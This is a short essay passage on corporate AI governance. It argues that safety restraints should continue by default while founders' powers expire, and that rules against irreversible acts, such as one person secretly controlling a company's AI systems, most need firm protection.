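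Expiry dates work less well in a company than in Jefferson's republic. When a rule lapses, the people it restrained are free again. In Jefferson's example those people were the public, but a company's safety rule restrains its managers, so the public loses protection when it lapses.

Whether a principle continues or lapses by default makes a large difference to its survival, even if nobody's views change. Suppose a board and a trust vote on a principle every five years, and each independently has an 80 per cent chance of wanting to keep it. If the principle continues unless both want to end it, it has an 82 per cent chance of surviving five votes (0.96<sup>5</sup>). If it lapses unless both want to renew it, the chance is 11 per cent (0.64<sup>5</sup>).

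Founders can let powers expire while restraints continue. Anthropic's founders hold a special share that begins to expire once too few of them remain, and powers like this should have an end date. A ban on releasing unreviewed models should stay in force until somebody makes the case for lifting it.

The rules that most need firm protection are those against acts that successors could not reverse. If a company wrongly delays a useful model for a year, patients who could have lived may die, but the company can still change the rule for everyone else. If one person secretly gains control of the AI systems that run the company, there may be nobody left who can change anything. A rule that no individual may control those systems alone would still limit later generations, so Jefferson would have had grounds to object. But it would also protect their ability to revise everything else, and they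 could amend the rule itself through a slow public procedure that required agreement from people outside the company.
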